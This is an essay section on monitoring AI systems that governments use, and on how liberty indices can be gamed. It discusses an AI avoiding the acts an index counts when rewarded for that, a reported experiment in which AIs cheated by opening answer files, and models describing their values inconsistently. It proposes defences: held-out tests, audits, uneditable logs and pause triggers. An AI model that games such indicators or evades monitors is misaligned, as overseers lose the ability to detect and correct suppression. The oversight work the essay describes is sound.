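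India set up a programme to study the indices that rate it, but a language model has probably already been trained on Freedom House's questions, V-Dem's codebook and articles about what they miss, because all of these are on the internet. The model could use this training to avoid the acts an index counts, if its instructions reward that, or equally to explain to a monitor what the index leaves out.

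Many small decisions are also easier to analyse than a few large ones. Suppose an AI approves 90 percent of applications for public meetings, but only 87 percent of those from the government's critics. With 100 applications from critics, chance typically moves their approval rate by about 3.4 points, so it could easily explain the difference. With 10,000, chance typically moves the rate by about 0.34 points, so the difference is far too large to be explained by chance.

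Monitors can also test the cause of an AI's decisions directly by giving it the same application twice, changing only whether the applicant has criticised the government, and repeating this thousands of times. They can't do this with a minister, who would remember the first decision. These tests work only if monitors can use the same version of the AI, with the same instructions, as the agency that makes the real decisions.

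An AI's work also usually leaves detailed records. Kouremetis and colleagues had another AI read the full record of each of the more than 1,500 attempts in their experiment. That AI missed some cheating in records longer than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. Monitors could similarly search an AI's records for suppression that the indicators don't count, though a delayed visa is harder to recognise as suppression than a command to open an answer file is to recognise as cheating.

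Developers can also change an AI's aims through training, which no monitor can do to a ruler. This helps only if the people who control the training want the AI to respect liberty. A government that commissions an AI to silence its critics can train it to do so, keep its records secret and refuse to let outsiders test it. The monitored actor is then the government, with the AI as one of its tools.

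### Governments that use AI to make suppression cheaper

Governments already use AI in this way. With AI, a government needs fewer people to read posts, follow critics or draft accusations. This can make uncounted suppression more worthwhile, as the new law did in the earlier example of a ruler with two methods.

Censorship is the clearest case. Freedom House reported in 2023 that laws in at least 22 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. Older filters search for banned words, which users avoid by writing in hints, but language models can understand many of these hints. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to flag, including a complaint about corrupt police officers. The leak is good evidence that someone was building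 such a system, but not that the state had used it. A post that is removed before anyone reads it leads to no arrest and no blocked website, so few indicators would register it.

AI also makes it easier to watch people. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The proposal does not prove that anyone built the tool. In February 2026 the company reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign to intimidate critics abroad, in which operatives had posed as US immigration officials. It is unclear how much the campaign itself relied on AI.

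Democracies can use the same methods. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Arrest counts don't include students who delete posts about Gaza for fear of losing their visas. In July 2025, however, an immigration official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, many of them from a private website. People may have done much of the work that early reports attributed to AI.

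The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman provide the best statistical evidence in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. Using the weather helps to separate the technology's effect from other differences between these places. The result suggests that the technology prevented some protests, though it cannot show whether people stayed at home because they were afraid or because the police stopped organisers earlier.

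When AI surveillance deters protests, arrests and beatings usually fall too, so several counts would improve in a city that had become less free. Monitors can check public contracts for purchases of these systems, and ask people whether they have avoided a meeting or deleted a post because someone might be watching. There is strong evidence that governments use AI to suppress dissent, but much less that they chose it to protect a score. Most would have reason to use it even if nobody published an index.

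### Whether an AI that values liberty needs an index

If an AI cared about people's freedom as such, it would see that delaying a critic's visa does some of the same damage as arresting the critic, and it would avoid both instead of looking for gaps in a list of liberties. On this view, developers should work on the AI's values instead of writing ever longer lists. *Teaching Claude Why* gives this view some support, because teaching principles improved behaviour in situations far from the training data, while training on the test cases did not.

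It is hard to verify that an AI has such values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning on good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Developers can therefore shape an AI's values, but monitors cannot infer those values from the examples of good behaviour in its training. Asking the AI is not enough either, because Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

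Behavioural tests help but can miss rare failures. If an AI makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an AI that makes a million decisions a day could wrong 3,000 people daily. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the decisions the AI will really face. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

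An AI with good values could also reach conclusions that people would reject. In the four-attribute example, an AI that sincerely wanted the highest welfare, while respecting the ban, would raise safety to about 4.1 and lower privacy and travel from 5 to about 4.1 each. People would be better off by the example's own measure, but they might still object that nobody asked them. Freedom House and V-Dem disagree about how much weight to give courts, elections and private life, so an AI that values liberty has to value some particular version of it. The people affected need a way to find out which version the AI is applying and to overrule it.

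An index is also only a small burden if the AI turns out to be trustworthy, and it may give the first sign that the AI is not. Having both good values and outside measurement is therefore better than having only one, provided that developers do not train the AI on the index itself.

### Monitoring methods that carry over

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Liberty monitors have mostly investigated incidents, because governments rarely let anyone test a policy in advance. With an AI, they can start earlier. They can forecast which methods would help it reach its goal without being counted by the indicators, and test whether it uses them before anyone puts it in charge.

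Some of these tests should cover liberties that the developers never used in training. A monitor with 40 questions about different liberties could give the developers 20 and keep the rest secret. If the AI does well on the first 20 and badly on the others, it has learned those particular questions. The monitor has to replace any question it reveals, because the developers may then train on it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason.

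Random audits can also be used on AI systems, and they cost much less when a computer can read the records. Audits restrain a ruler who fears the penalty, but an AI may not respond to the threat of a fine or bad publicity. Auditing an AI is therefore useful mainly because people can correct it or switch it off if they find a problem.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as examining an AI's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. For liberties, that other evidence should include information from people, because records may show that an AI delayed 400 visas but not that 50 researchers gave up applying. Comparing the treatment of named critics with that of similar people who never criticised anyone works as well for monitoring an AI as for monitoring a tax office. A cumulative baseline also works as well for both, as long as someone checks the AI's daily or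 weekly instead of once a year.

Expert coding works less well for an AI than for a government. An expert on a country can draw on years of news reports and conversations with people who live there, but few outsiders know how a particular AI makes its decisions. Experts can still judge whether its decisions restrict freedom if they get a random sample of them with the names removed.

The warnings about pressure on raters apply here with little change. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at what seven developers had published about their models. Four had evaluated hacking ability, but none reported checking those results for cheating. A developer that tests its own AI has a reason to stop checking once the score is good. Monitors should therefore be able to choose their own tests, keep a copy of the AI's records that neither the developer nor the government can edit, and publish without asking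 either for permission.

They also need to agree in advance with the AI's overseers on which findings would lead to a pause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy works only if people can change the target in time. Overseers should practise stopping the AI while little depends on it. If it runs hospitals and borders by the time an indicator falls, switching it off may do too much harm.
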